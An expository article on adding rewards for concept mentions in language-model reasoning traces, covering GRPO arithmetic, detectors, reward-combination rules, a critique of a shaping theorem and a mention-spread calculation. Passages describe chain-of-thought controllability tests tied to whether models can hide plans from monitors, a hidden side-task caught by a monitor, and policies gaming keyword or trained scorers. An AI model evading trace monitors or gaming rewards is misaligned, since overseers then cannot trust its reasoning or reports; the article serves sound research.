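# Rewarding Language Models for What Their Reasoning Mentions

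## What is a reasoning trace, and why change it with a reward?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before it gives its final answer. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the tokens before it, so the trace can influence the answer. Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write long traces, sometimes thousands of tokens per question. Tags around the trace let software distinguish it from the answer.

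Suppose someone asks such a model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes two hours and thirty-five minutes. The trace might read:

> Two hours after 9:40 is 11:40. Another 35 minutes makes 12:15. Let me check by going backwards: 12:15 less 2:35 is 9:40. Good.

The model then answers "12:15". A developer who trains the model on questions like this one normally grades only the answer. But the developer could also use a trace reward, a reward term that grades the trace, for example by adding a small bonus whenever the trace mentions checking.

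Developers have had practical reasons to try this. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI found that an early version of its reasoning model mixed English and Chinese in one trace, so it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Others want traces that help a human or automatic overseer catch misbehaviour. A more ambitious idea is that a model which regularly writes about some consideration, such as whether it has permission for what it is about to do, will come to act on it. Whether it will depends a good deal on what training does to a trace, so the discussion starts with training that does not score the trace.

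### From a score to a change in the text

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes the version used to train reasoning models as a loop: sample several answers to each question, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat. The model is called a *policy*, a probability distribution over the texts it may write in response to a prompt. One complete sample, trace and answer together, is a *rollout*. The *reward* is a number that a rule or judge assigns to the rollout, and an *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. For arithmetic, a short program can extract the answer, compare it with the right one and return 1 or 0.

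A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy question nearly every rollout earns it. Training needs to know how much better a rollout did than some baseline, and that difference is the *advantage*. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to supply the baseline. Shao and colleagues did away with the second network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, scores them all, and computes the advantage of rollout i from its reward r and the rewards of its neighbours:

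$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here are four invented rollouts for the train question, with an outcome reward.

| Rollout | What the trace contains | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds the hours, adds the minutes, checks backwards | 12:15 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | Adds the hours, adds the minutes | 12:15 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | Misreads the departure as 9:45 and the journey as 2:30, so that the errors cancel | 12:15 | 1 | +0.58 |
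| D | Adds the hours correctly, then slips on the minutes | 12:05 | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets 0.25/0.433, or 0.58, and the wrong one gets −0.75/0.433, or −1.73. Rarer results get larger values. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, and one wrong answer among 63 right ones would get about −7.9. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a bias of the method, because questions on which the rollouts nearly agree get extra weight. If all the rollouts get the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

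The update then raises the probability of each token in a rollout if the rollout's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in a single round.

There is usually one more term, the *KL penalty* (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two statisticians who defined the measure). Over thousands of steps of training for reward, a policy can drift far from the model that the developer started with, and this term penalizes the drift. A frozen copy of an earlier model serves as the reference. For each token, the computer takes the ratio ρ of the reference's probability to the policy's. The penalty is ρ − log ρ − 1, multiplied by a coefficient β. If the two models give the token the same probability, ρ is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the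 reference gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.9, the penalty before multiplying by β is about 1.31.

Differentiating the expression shows that the KL penalty pulls back on a token that has become more likely with strength β(1 − ρ), which can never exceed β. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04, so the pull on the token in the example is about 0.036, compared with a push of 0.58 from one of the correct rollouts above. *DeepSeek-R1* used a coefficient of 0.001, forty times smaller, and its developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, after which the penalty no longer counted the earlier drift. *AgentMath* (2025), a method for training models to do mathematics with software tools, drops the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

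Even a weak KL penalty can matter for some tokens. When a phrase is equally common in good and bad rollouts, the updates from the advantages roughly cancel over many groups, leaving mostly the KL penalty. The penalty applies to changes in wording whether or not they change the meaning.

### Nobody grades the trace, and all of it changes

Rollouts A, B and C all have the same advantage, although one trace includes a check, one does not, and one reaches the right time through two errors. In *Agon*, Beliaev (2026) uses the term "the problem of the unscored trace" for the fact that two rollouts with the same answer get the same advantage, however the model reasoned. The reward used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the early version that mixed its languages, had one part for a correct answer and another for putting the trace and the answer between the right tags. Neither part depended on what the trace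 contained. The developers left the content free because they suspected that reasoning patterns prescribed by people would limit what the model could discover.

The update still affects every token in the trace, because GRPO with an outcome reward gives all tokens in a rollout the same advantage. The slips in rollout C become more probable along with its answer. The correct first step of rollout D becomes less probable because of a later mistake. Training works despite this because it makes many updates. Correct first steps occur mostly in rollouts that end with correct answers, so they become more probable over thousands of groups. Two errors rarely cancel out, and the same errors usually lead to wrong answers, so they become less probable.

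Phrases can spread in the same way. If traces that contain "let me check" end in right answers more often than others, the phrase will become more common even if no grader looks for it. DeepSeek-AI saw a sudden rise in the word "wait" in the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Zero during training. The company presents this as a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its steps. That is plausible, but the word would also become more common if it merely tended to appear alongside some other habit that improved the answers.

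A trace reward therefore adds a second pressure, aimed at content the developer has chosen, to the one already acting on every token. With a bonus for checking, rollout A would earn a higher reward than B and C, and the update would favour its trace over theirs even though all three answers are the same.

A developer may want the bonus to change the wording of the trace, the reasoning it expresses (the steps on which the answer depends), or the model's conduct, such as the answer it gives, the command it runs, or the request it refuses. A program can count words, but the same count can come from different reasoning. In rollout A, "let me check" is followed by a subtraction, but a model could write the same words and go straight to the answer. A developer who cares about conduct but measures wording is assuming that the words reflect the reasoning and that the reasoning determines the conduct,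 and either assumption may be wrong.

The wording of a trace can change completely without changing what the model does. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the company's current flagship model, testers asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything except the question. GPT-6 Astra filled its trace with sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The question tested recall, which may need no written steps. In another test, OpenAI had Astra work on a programming task while secretly solving mathematical problems that it could not solve without a trace. Astra solved them, but a monitoring model that could read everything always noticed. On problems that difficult, the trace seems to contain reasoning that the model cannot do without writing it down.

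### Why not simply ask?

A developer who wants a model to mention checking, or to stop mentioning something else, could ask for that in the prompt, which takes much less work than a training run. Models follow instructions about their answers fairly well, so one might expect them to follow instructions about their traces too.

In March 2026, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* that this expectation was mostly wrong. They worked with OpenAI to build CoT-Control, a test suite of 14,076 tasks. Each task combines an instruction about the trace with a problem from an established benchmark in science, general knowledge, programming or tool use. Some instructions require the model to leave out content, such as the word "chromosome" in a genetics problem. Others require it to add content, such as a given word at the end of each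 sentence, or to change the style, for instance by writing only in lowercase. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

The researchers tested 13 models. According to OpenAI's accompanying post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models generally understood the task, but their traces often included a remark that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 2.7% of its traces, compared with 61.9% when the instruction applied to its final answer.

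The abstract of *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, in the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a rate of 5% instead of 2.7%. The model fails at least 95% of the time on either figure, but the two are described differently. The 2.7% is the rate at which the model controls its trace, which reads as an overall score. The 5% is the rate "on instructions like" avoiding "chromosome", which could mean the instructions to suppress a word or the whole suite after some rescoring. The paper does not specify which.

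Larger models complied somewhat more. Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer, and it tended to fall on harder problems, where the model needs its trace to get the answer right. It also fell over the course of reinforcement learning. Across successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model trained on mathematics, the compliance score dropped by more than a factor of ten from start to end. Four families of models also complied less after reasoning training. Better prompting helped little. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised compliance by at most 4 percentage points, and prompts that an automatic search had tuned for compliance transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction.

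The paper presents these results as good news, because a model that cannot shape its trace on request probably cannot hide a plan from someone reading the trace. It also notes that obeying a formatting rule is only a proxy for deliberate evasion. The same results are an obstacle for anyone who wants to put a concept into a trace.

An earlier benchmark, *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), supports this finding. It tested six open models on 300 questions with instructions about language, length, format and punctuation. The models complied in 15.6% of traces on average and in 57.3% of answers. Compliance varied widely with the type of instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model produced a trace in capital letters.

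By September 2026, the newest models followed instructions about their reasoning traces more often. Because long traces are harder to control, OpenAI now compares models on traces of similar length, so its new scores can't be compared with the 15.4% from March. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. The UK's AI Security Institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its own test, with a marked decline over longer stretches of reasoning. OpenAI does not claim to know the cause, but it reports that compliance rose along with the ability to answer without any written reasoning. That would make sense, because a model that does not need its trace can fill it with anything.

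An instruction may therefore be enough for a model like Astra on a short task. But it has to be in every prompt, and whoever writes the prompt can leave it out or contradict it. A reward changes the policy, so the model has the tendency even without the instruction.

Many models do not comply, but this does not show that their traces resist change. None of the studies above rewarded a model for following the instruction. They measured how a fixed policy responded to it, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) shows how misleading that can be. The paper examines the probabilities that two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, assign to the opening of a trace. With no instruction, the token "Okay" had a probability of 99.89% in one model and 99.52% in the other. Instructions such as writing in capitals raised the probability of a suitable opening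 in every case tested, but the average stayed below 0.25%, so almost no sampled trace showed the effect.

The researchers then barred the models from opening with "Okay" or "Alright" and left the rest of the trace alone. Average compliance over eight kinds of instruction rose from 7.8% to 25.4% in Qwen and from 2.9% to 22.5% in OLMo, and including an example of a compliant trace in the prompt raised it to 49.0% and 37.4%. A good part of the failure therefore came from the models' habitual first word. Starting the trace with compliant text helped less with instructions to leave something out, and models that did well on those instructions tended to do worse on instructions to add or restyle something. Adding a mention and removing one may be different problems for a model, and a reward might well also work better for one than the other.

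Reinforcement learning requires the desired text to appear in some of the rollouts. If a suitable opening has a probability of 0.25%, only about one in twenty-five groups of sixteen rollouts will contain it, and the other groups will have nothing to reinforce. A mention of a concept is more likely to appear, since it can occur anywhere in the trace and in many wordings. When some rollouts mention the concept and others don't, a trace reward gives them different advantages and the update can begin.

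There is direct evidence that training can change the trace in ways that instructions could not. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B on synthetic examples of compliant traces, and its compliance score rose from 0.11 to 0.27. Van Deventer and colleagues cite later work in which a small amount of fine-tuning also raised compliance. Both cases used examples instead of a reward, and 0.27 is still low. One CoT-Control author has suggested, as a hypothesis, that earlier Claude models scored higher than recent ones because their training had put pressure on the trace.

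Researchers can also leave the weights unchanged and edit the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it writes. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues added a fixed vector to those activations, which increased backtracking and expressions of uncertainty in the trace. Subtracting the vector reduced both. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues used an outcome reward to train such vectors while keeping the original weights frozen. In one model, the vector near the final layers made connecting words such as "because" and "therefore" more likely.

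## How is a reward for mentioning a concept built?

To reward a mention, a developer must write a program that reads a trace and returns a number. The program needs a detector that decides whether the trace mentions the concept, a formula that turns the detector's output into a score, and a rule that combines the score with the outcome reward. A mistake in any of these can teach the policy unwanted behavior. For example, a badly chosen combination rule can reward a wrong answer more than a right one.

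For example, a developer might be training a model to repair software. The developer gives the model a project with a bug, lets it edit the files and then runs the project's tests. The outcome reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The developer would also like the model to consider in its trace whether it has permission to make the changes it is planning.

### Detecting a mention

The simplest detector is a program that searches the trace for words such as "permission", "authorized" and "allowed". It takes very little compute, gives the same result every time, and lets anyone see why a trace matched. But it produces false positives. In a software project, "permission denied" is usually an error message about a file, and "the function is allowed to return nothing" is about the code. It also produces false negatives. "The user only asked me to read this folder, so I'll leave the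 settings alone" is exactly what the developer wants, but it contains none of the words. Adding words to the list reduces the false negatives but increases the false positives.

DeepSeek-AI made a list of words to count reflection in its model's reasoning traces. Three people proposed words, and the merged list of ten included "wait" and "verify", along with "but" and "however", which often appear when the model isn't reconsidering anything. Such a list may be good enough for tracking a trend over training, but a reward based on it would credit the model for every use of "but".

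A trained classifier can recognize a paraphrase. It is usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of the next word, and trained on traces labelled by people or another model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin, notes that such a classifier gives no reason for its score, and that the extra training can distort what the underlying model had learned, so the classifier copes less well with text unlike its examples. A permission classifier would tend to miss phrasings absent from its examples, and it might respond to a cautious tone if cautious traces happened to carry the label. The policy's writing also changes during training, so a classifier that was accurate at the start soon has to score text unlike the traces that were labelled.

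*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-AI did not use trained scorers for reasoning tasks because policies had exploited such scorers in large training runs, and because retraining the scorers takes computing time. The company did use them for general requests, where no program can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage. The helpfulness scorer scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety scorer, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored the reasoning trace as well. It therefore rewarded the trace for the absence of harmful content, not for the presence of a concept.

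The remaining option is a judging model, a general-purpose language model that reads the trace along with a written rubric. A developer might write in the rubric that a trace counts if it discusses permission to make the changes, and that error messages about files don't count. The developer can correct this definition by editing a sentence, without new labels or retraining. The judge can answer yes or no, or the program can use the probability the judge gives to "yes" as a graded score.

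Judges also make errors. A judge may accept "I have considered permissions" when the rest of the trace never discusses them, and it may overlook one relevant clause among thousands of tokens. Pan and colleagues also note that language models tend to favour their own text and, when comparing two texts, to favour the one in a particular position. The bias towards their own text is a concern when the judge and the policy are versions of the same model.

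Developers can combine detectors. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a filter around DeepSeek's public service that first compares each user's query with a keyword list, then sends only the conversations that match to a judging model with a rubric of eleven safety standards. This saves many calls to the judge. The judge can remove the list's false positives, but conversations the list wrongly misses never reach it.

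A developer can estimate any detector's error rates before training by reading a sample of traces, but those rates apply only to the starting policy. During training, a phrase that triggers the detector by mistake receives the same reward as a real mention, and it may well be easier to produce. At least one model has gamed a keyword reward.

### From a finding to a score

Suppose a trace of 400 words uses three different words from the permission list, twelve times in all. A present-or-absent score gives it 1. A capped count divides the number of matches by a target and caps the result at 1, so with a target of five different words the trace scores 3/5, or 0.6. A share-of-text score gives it 12/400, or 0.03.

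The present-or-absent score rewards only one mention, so the easiest way to earn it is to add a stock sentence. Once every rollout in a group contains that sentence, they all receive the same score, and it stops contributing to the advantage. A capped count keeps rewarding further mentions until the trace reaches the target. If the count includes only different words, rather than all occurrences, the policy gains nothing from repeating a word, although it could still gain from a sentence that strings five different ones together.

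A share can go up without any new mention. If the model cuts 200 words of unrelated reasoning from the example, the share doubles to 0.06. A share is therefore a poor score for a concept that deserves a sentence or two, but it suits a property that every word should have, such as being in the right language.

### Joining the score to the outcome reward

Write $r_o$ for the outcome reward, $m$ for the trace score between 0 and 1, and $w$ for the weight the developer gives the trace. The common rules are then

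$$\text{sum: } r_o + w\,m \qquad \text{product: } r_o \times m \qquad \text{correctness gate: } r_o\,(1 + w\,m)$$

With the gate, a trace gets the bonus only when its answer is right. The table shows four invented traces for the software task, with the concept scored as present or absent. Each cell gives the reward and, in brackets, the advantage GRPO would compute if the four traces formed a group.

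| Trace | Outcome only | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 1.5 | Product | Gate, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, considers permission | 1 (+1.00) | 1.5 (+1.34) | 2.5 (+1.39) | 1 (+1.73) | 1.5 (+1.35) |
| Tests pass, no mention | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.45) | 1 (−0.28) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Tests fail, considers permission | 0 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−0.45) | 1.5 (+0.28) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.96) |
| Tests fail, no mention | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.34) | 0 (−1.39) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.96) |

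Only the sum with the larger weight ranks a failed repair that mentions the concept above a successful one that doesn't. This can happen whenever $w\,m$ exceeds the value of a right answer. If mentions are counted without a cap, even a small weight can be enough. At 0.1 per mention, it takes eleven mentions. The product never ranks the failed repair higher, but it gives a successful repair without the mention the same zero as a failure, and the update makes both less likely.

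The weight matters less than it appears to, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four repairs fail and two of the traces consider permission. Under the sum, the rewards are $w$, $w$, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, whether $w$ is 0.5 or 0.005. The sum therefore trains the mention at full strength on problems the model never solves, and it also reinforces the failed work around the mention. The gate gives every rollout in such a group zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. When all four repairs succeed, the weight cancels under the gate too. Without the division by the standard deviation, a smaller weight does reduce the mention's influence on training.

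Despite this advantage, the gate works only where the answer can be checked, and it is awkward for a concept like permission. A model that stops because it notices it isn't allowed to edit a file leaves the tests failing and gets nothing, while one that considers permission and then edits the file anyway gets the full bonus if the tests pass. The outcome reward is arguably at fault, since it should count a justified refusal as a success. But a gate makes the trace reward depend on getting that right, whereas the sum with a weight of 0.5 would still give the refusal 0.5.

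A negative weight turns the bonus into a charge, like the penalty on reflection words in the training of the language model Mellum2.

### Two rewards that add

The closest published match to a simple reward for mentions comes from Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*. They wanted a model to reason about emotions in text, images, audio and video by way of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on worked examples and then trained it with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and this reward:

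$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{structure}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{content}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{process}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

$R_{\text{content}}$ is the outcome reward. The other three depend on the text around the answer. $R_{\text{structure}}$ is the share of required tags and step headings that appear in the right order. For $R_{\text{consistency}}$, a judging model looks for contradictions within the trace or between the trace and the input, and the score is 1.0 if it finds none and 0.1 if it finds any. $R_{\text{process}}$ is the reward for mentions. It uses a list of words such as "belief", "intention" and "desire", and it is a capped count of different words:

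$$R_{\text{process}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{number of different listed words in the trace}}{\eta}\right)$$

where η is the number of words needed for full marks. Luo and colleagues describe the weight of 0.1 as a gentle stylistic nudge, kept small to reduce the risk of keyword stuffing. They also trained with other weights and averaged the results over the three levels of their benchmark:

| Weight on theory-of-mind words | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
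|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score | 63.99 | 64.70 | 63.65 | 62.31 |

The best weight scores 0.71 points higher than a weight of zero, while adding the consistency reward to the structure and content rewards raised scores on the three levels by 2.5 to 3.5 points. The 0.71-point gain could be noise, since there is only one score for each weight and no measure of how much repeated runs differ. The 2.39-point drop between weights of 0.1 and 0.5 is less likely to be noise. Luo and colleagues attribute it to the model prioritizing keyword frequency over logical correctness. But their formula counts a repeated word only once, so a model would more naturally exploit it by using more of the listed words. The comparison reports benchmark scores but not how many listed words the traces contained, so it doesn't show what the model was doing.

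The reward for structure also worked best at a middle weight. The chosen weight of 0.4 gave the same 64.70, and 1.0 gave 63.80. A weight of 0.1 gave 61.25 because many outputs no longer had the tags that the scoring program needed.

No single trace term in this reward is worth more than the right answer, but the trace terms together are. Leaving structure aside, a right answer whose trace contains one contradiction and no listed words earns 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1. A wrong answer with a consistent trace and full marks for vocabulary earns 0 + 1.0 + 0.1, which is also 1.1. If the wrong answer also follows the template better, it scores higher. A developer who adds the rewards together therefore has to compare the outcome reward with the total of the trace rewards.

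DeepSeek's language reward is a sum too, with a share of text as its score. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

The company added this directly to the rest of the reward, for both reasoning and other tasks. A trace with one word in twenty in the wrong language earns 0.95, so the differences among traces mostly in the right language are small compared with the reward of 1 for a right answer. These differences still determine the advantages when every answer in the group is right. The detector is easier to define than one for permission, but someone still has to decide hard cases, such as whether a Chinese trace about a program should lose reward for quoting English function names.

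To measure how the language reward affected performance, DeepSeek-AI trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent, whereas without it they mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower, which the company accepted in order to get traces people could read. The mixing may have helped the model to reason, or the language reward may have competed with the reward for correct answers. The comparison covers only one model and doesn't show which explanation is right.

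Other developers report no such loss in performance. *Think Natively* (2025) describes M-Thinker, a set of models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, trained with a language-consistency reward and a second reward for aligning the model's reasoning across languages. The models did better on both consistency and accuracy on two multilingual benchmarks. Because the second reward was meant to improve the reasoning, the result shows that a developer can sometimes make up for a loss from the language reward by adding another reward, but not that the language reward causes no loss by itself.

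### A reward behind a gate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, put a trace reward behind a correctness gate. Their Thinking Reward Model scores how well a trace reasons, not whether it mentions anything, but a mention score would fit into the same formula:

$$r = r_v\,\bigl(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_t)\bigr)$$

Here $r_v$ is the outcome reward, 0 or 1, and $r_t$ is the trace score, which can be any number. The sigmoid function maps $r_t$ to a value between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, as in all the main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one between 0.8 and 1, so every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

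The scorer combines a judging model with a trained classifier. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, maps how the steps of each trace depend on one another, then compares two traces for the same question on whether their overall structure and individual steps are sound and efficient. Zhang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and kept only consistent verdicts, to counter the judge's bias towards one position. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 103,000 of these pairs. They used only traces with right answers, so that the classifier would learn to assess the reasoning rather than just the correctness of the answer. This suits the gate, under which the classifier's score for a trace with a wrong answer never counts.

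On 1,497 held-out pairs, the classifier agreed with the label 88.6% of the time. The same judge, prompted to compare the raw traces without the map, agreed only 78.6% of the time, mostly because it returned 232 ties. Excluding ties, it agreed 93% of the time. The judge had produced the labels by following the longer procedure, so these figures measure how well each method reproduces that procedure, not whether people would agree with it.

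Zhang and colleagues trained three models with the outcome reward alone and with the gated reward. They tested the models on ten benchmarks, five in science and general reasoning and five in mathematics. The table gives the average percentage scores.

| Model | Science and general: outcome only | With trace reward | Mathematics: outcome only | With trace reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
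| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 | 31.1 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 24.2 |

The gains were 2.0 to 3.9 points, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 11% more computing time. With the same gate but an older scorer, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, the gains over the outcome reward were 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the improvement depends partly on the scorer.

The Thinking Reward Model tends to give higher scores to traces that reach right answers, even when it has no information about the answer. When it was used to pick the best of 16 traces from Qwen3-8B on a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 64.0%. A reward for mentions shouldn't be expected to do the same, because traces that mention permission or a belief may be no more likely to reach right answers.

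### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A developer might hope to add a trace reward without changing which policy is best, so that the reward could only help training. Zhang and colleagues claim as a theorem that their gate preserves the set of optimal policies. They base the proof on *potential-based shaping*, a result that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999.

The idea is to pay the model for progress and take the payment back at the end. Call the prompt plus everything written so far a state, $s$. The developer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number. When the model writes a token and moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an added reward of

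$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Set γ to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. When the added rewards of a whole rollout are summed, each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. What remains is the potential of the finished text minus the potential of the prompt:

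$$\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All rollouts for a prompt share the same $\Phi(s_0)$. If every finished text has a potential of zero, shaping adds the same total to each rollout's reward, so neither the differences between those rewards nor the best policies change.

For permission, the potential could be 0 until the trace considers whether the model has permission, 0.5 from then on, and 0 again once the answer is complete. The model gains 0.5 at the mention and loses 0.5 with the last token. In methods that score individual tokens, the early reward can speed up learning. GRPO with one reward per rollout uses only the total, to which the shaping adds zero with or without the mention, so the shaping would have no effect.

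A plain bonus gives the same reward for a mention but never takes it back, so it can change which policy is best. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time if it never considers permission and 90% of the time if it always does, perhaps because the extra text distracts it. The outcome reward alone favours never considering permission. With a bonus of 0.1 for the mention, the average rewards become 0.95 and 1.00, which favours always considering it. When the bonus is added to the outcome reward, the policy with the highest total can be less accurate than the most accurate one available by at most $w$, the size of the bonus. The best policy stays the same only if it would have made the mention anyway or if the bonus is too small to outweigh the loss of accuracy.

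The gate has the same problem in a milder form, and the theorem is wrong as stated. For example, two right answers could have traces that score 0.9 and 0.1 after the sigmoid. The outcome reward gives both answers 1, so a policy that always writes the first is optimal, and so is one that always writes the second. With α at 0.2, the gated rewards are 0.98 and 0.82, so the second policy drops out of the set of optimal policies.

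The proof fails in two places. It defines the potential of a partial trace as its quality score if the final answer is right and zero otherwise. The method requires the potential to depend only on the state, but the same partial trace can lead to a right answer in one rollout and a wrong one in another. The proof also sets the potential to zero for the prompt but not for the finished text. This leaves $\Phi(s_T)$, which is the bonus that the formula adds and which differs from one rollout to the next. Without this bonus, the Thinking Reward Model could not score one right answer above another, which is what Zhang and colleagues built it to do.

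A weaker claim holds when a model can answer every question correctly. Any policy that is optimal under the gate then also answers every question correctly, and the trace score only selects among right answers. If the model can't answer every question correctly, a less accurate policy can earn a higher reward. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 95% of the time with a trace score near 0, and another is right 80% of the time with a score near 1. With α at 0.2, the average rewards are about 0.76 and 0.80, so the less accurate way earns more. The gate also limits this loss of accuracy, since the policy with the highest reward has at least a fraction 1 − α of the best accuracy available, or 80% of it in this example.

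The gains that Zhang and colleagues measured do not depend on the theorem. In their experiments, the gated reward improved average accuracy in every case. In Luo and colleagues' work, scores fell at weights of 0.3 and 0.5, as one would expect if the vocabulary bonus had begun to encourage the rewarded words at the expense of correct answers.

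## How quickly does a rewarded mention spread during training?

Training with a trace reward should raise the mention rate, the share of rollouts whose trace mentions the concept. The number of steps this takes determines what the run costs and how long the developer has to notice a faulty detector before its errors spread. No published experiment seems to have rewarded a model for mentioning a chosen concept and plotted the mention rate against the training step. Luo and colleagues rewarded theory-of-mind words, but their comparison of weights gives benchmark scores and no word counts. An idealised calculation can still show what the speed depends on, and experiments with related rewards allow a partial check.

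### A policy with one choice

The calculation is the author's own and does not come from a published source. Suppose that in each rollout the policy makes a single choice, to mention permission or not, and that nothing else about the rollouts varies. Write the mention rate p as

$$p = \sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

where θ is the log-odds of a mention. It is −4.6 when the mention rate is 1%, −2.2 at 10% and 0 at 50%. Training changes θ, and p follows.

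Each mention earns a bonus b, so the average reward from mentions is bp. Training moves θ in proportion to how steeply the average reward rises with it. Call that slope the push:

$$\text{push without normalisation} = \frac{d(bp)}{d\theta} = b\,p(1-p)$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the rollouts mention permission and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. The update compares rollouts that contain the mention with rollouts that don't, and at either extreme one of those groups is nearly empty.

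GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only the mention varies, that standard deviation is b√(p(1 − p)) in a large group, and the push becomes

$$\text{push with GRPO} = \frac{b\,p(1-p)}{b\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The bonus cancels out, as the weight did in the group of four failed repairs. The division also helps rare mentions most. At a mention rate of 1%, the push is about 0.1, compared with about 0.01 times b without the division.

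The time the mention rate takes to reach 50% is the integral of one divided by the push, taken over θ from its starting value to its value at 50%. If o is the odds against a mention at the start, (1 − p)/p, this time is o − 1/o + 2 ln o without normalisation and 2(√o − 1/√o) with it.

| Mention rate at the start | Time to 50%, without normalisation | Time to 50%, with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 |
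| 1% | 108 | 20 |
| 10% | 13 | 5 |
| 25% | 5 | 2 |

These times are in scaled units, and the number of training steps in a unit depends on the learning rate and on how strongly the model's weights affect θ. The middle column also has to be divided by b before it can be compared with the last one. With a bonus of 0.1, the rise from 1% takes 1,080 units without normalisation and still takes 20 with GRPO.

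For rare mentions, a starting rate ten times lower makes the wait about ten times longer without normalisation and about three times longer with it. Much of the wait comes at the beginning. Without normalisation, a policy that starts at 1% takes 108 units to reach 50%, and the first 51 only get it to 2%. A developer who looked at the graph halfway through would see a nearly flat line and might reasonably conclude that the bonus had failed. With GRPO, the first doubling takes 6 of the 20 units. In both cases the curve flattens again near the top, and going from 50% to 99% takes as long as going from 1% to 50%.

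### Most small groups contain no mention

The GRPO column assumes very large groups, but developers often sample only 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt. At a mention rate of 1%, the chance that a group of 8 contains at least one mention is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. The other 92.3% of groups provide no training signal for the mention. The chance rises to 15% with 16 rollouts and 47% with 64.

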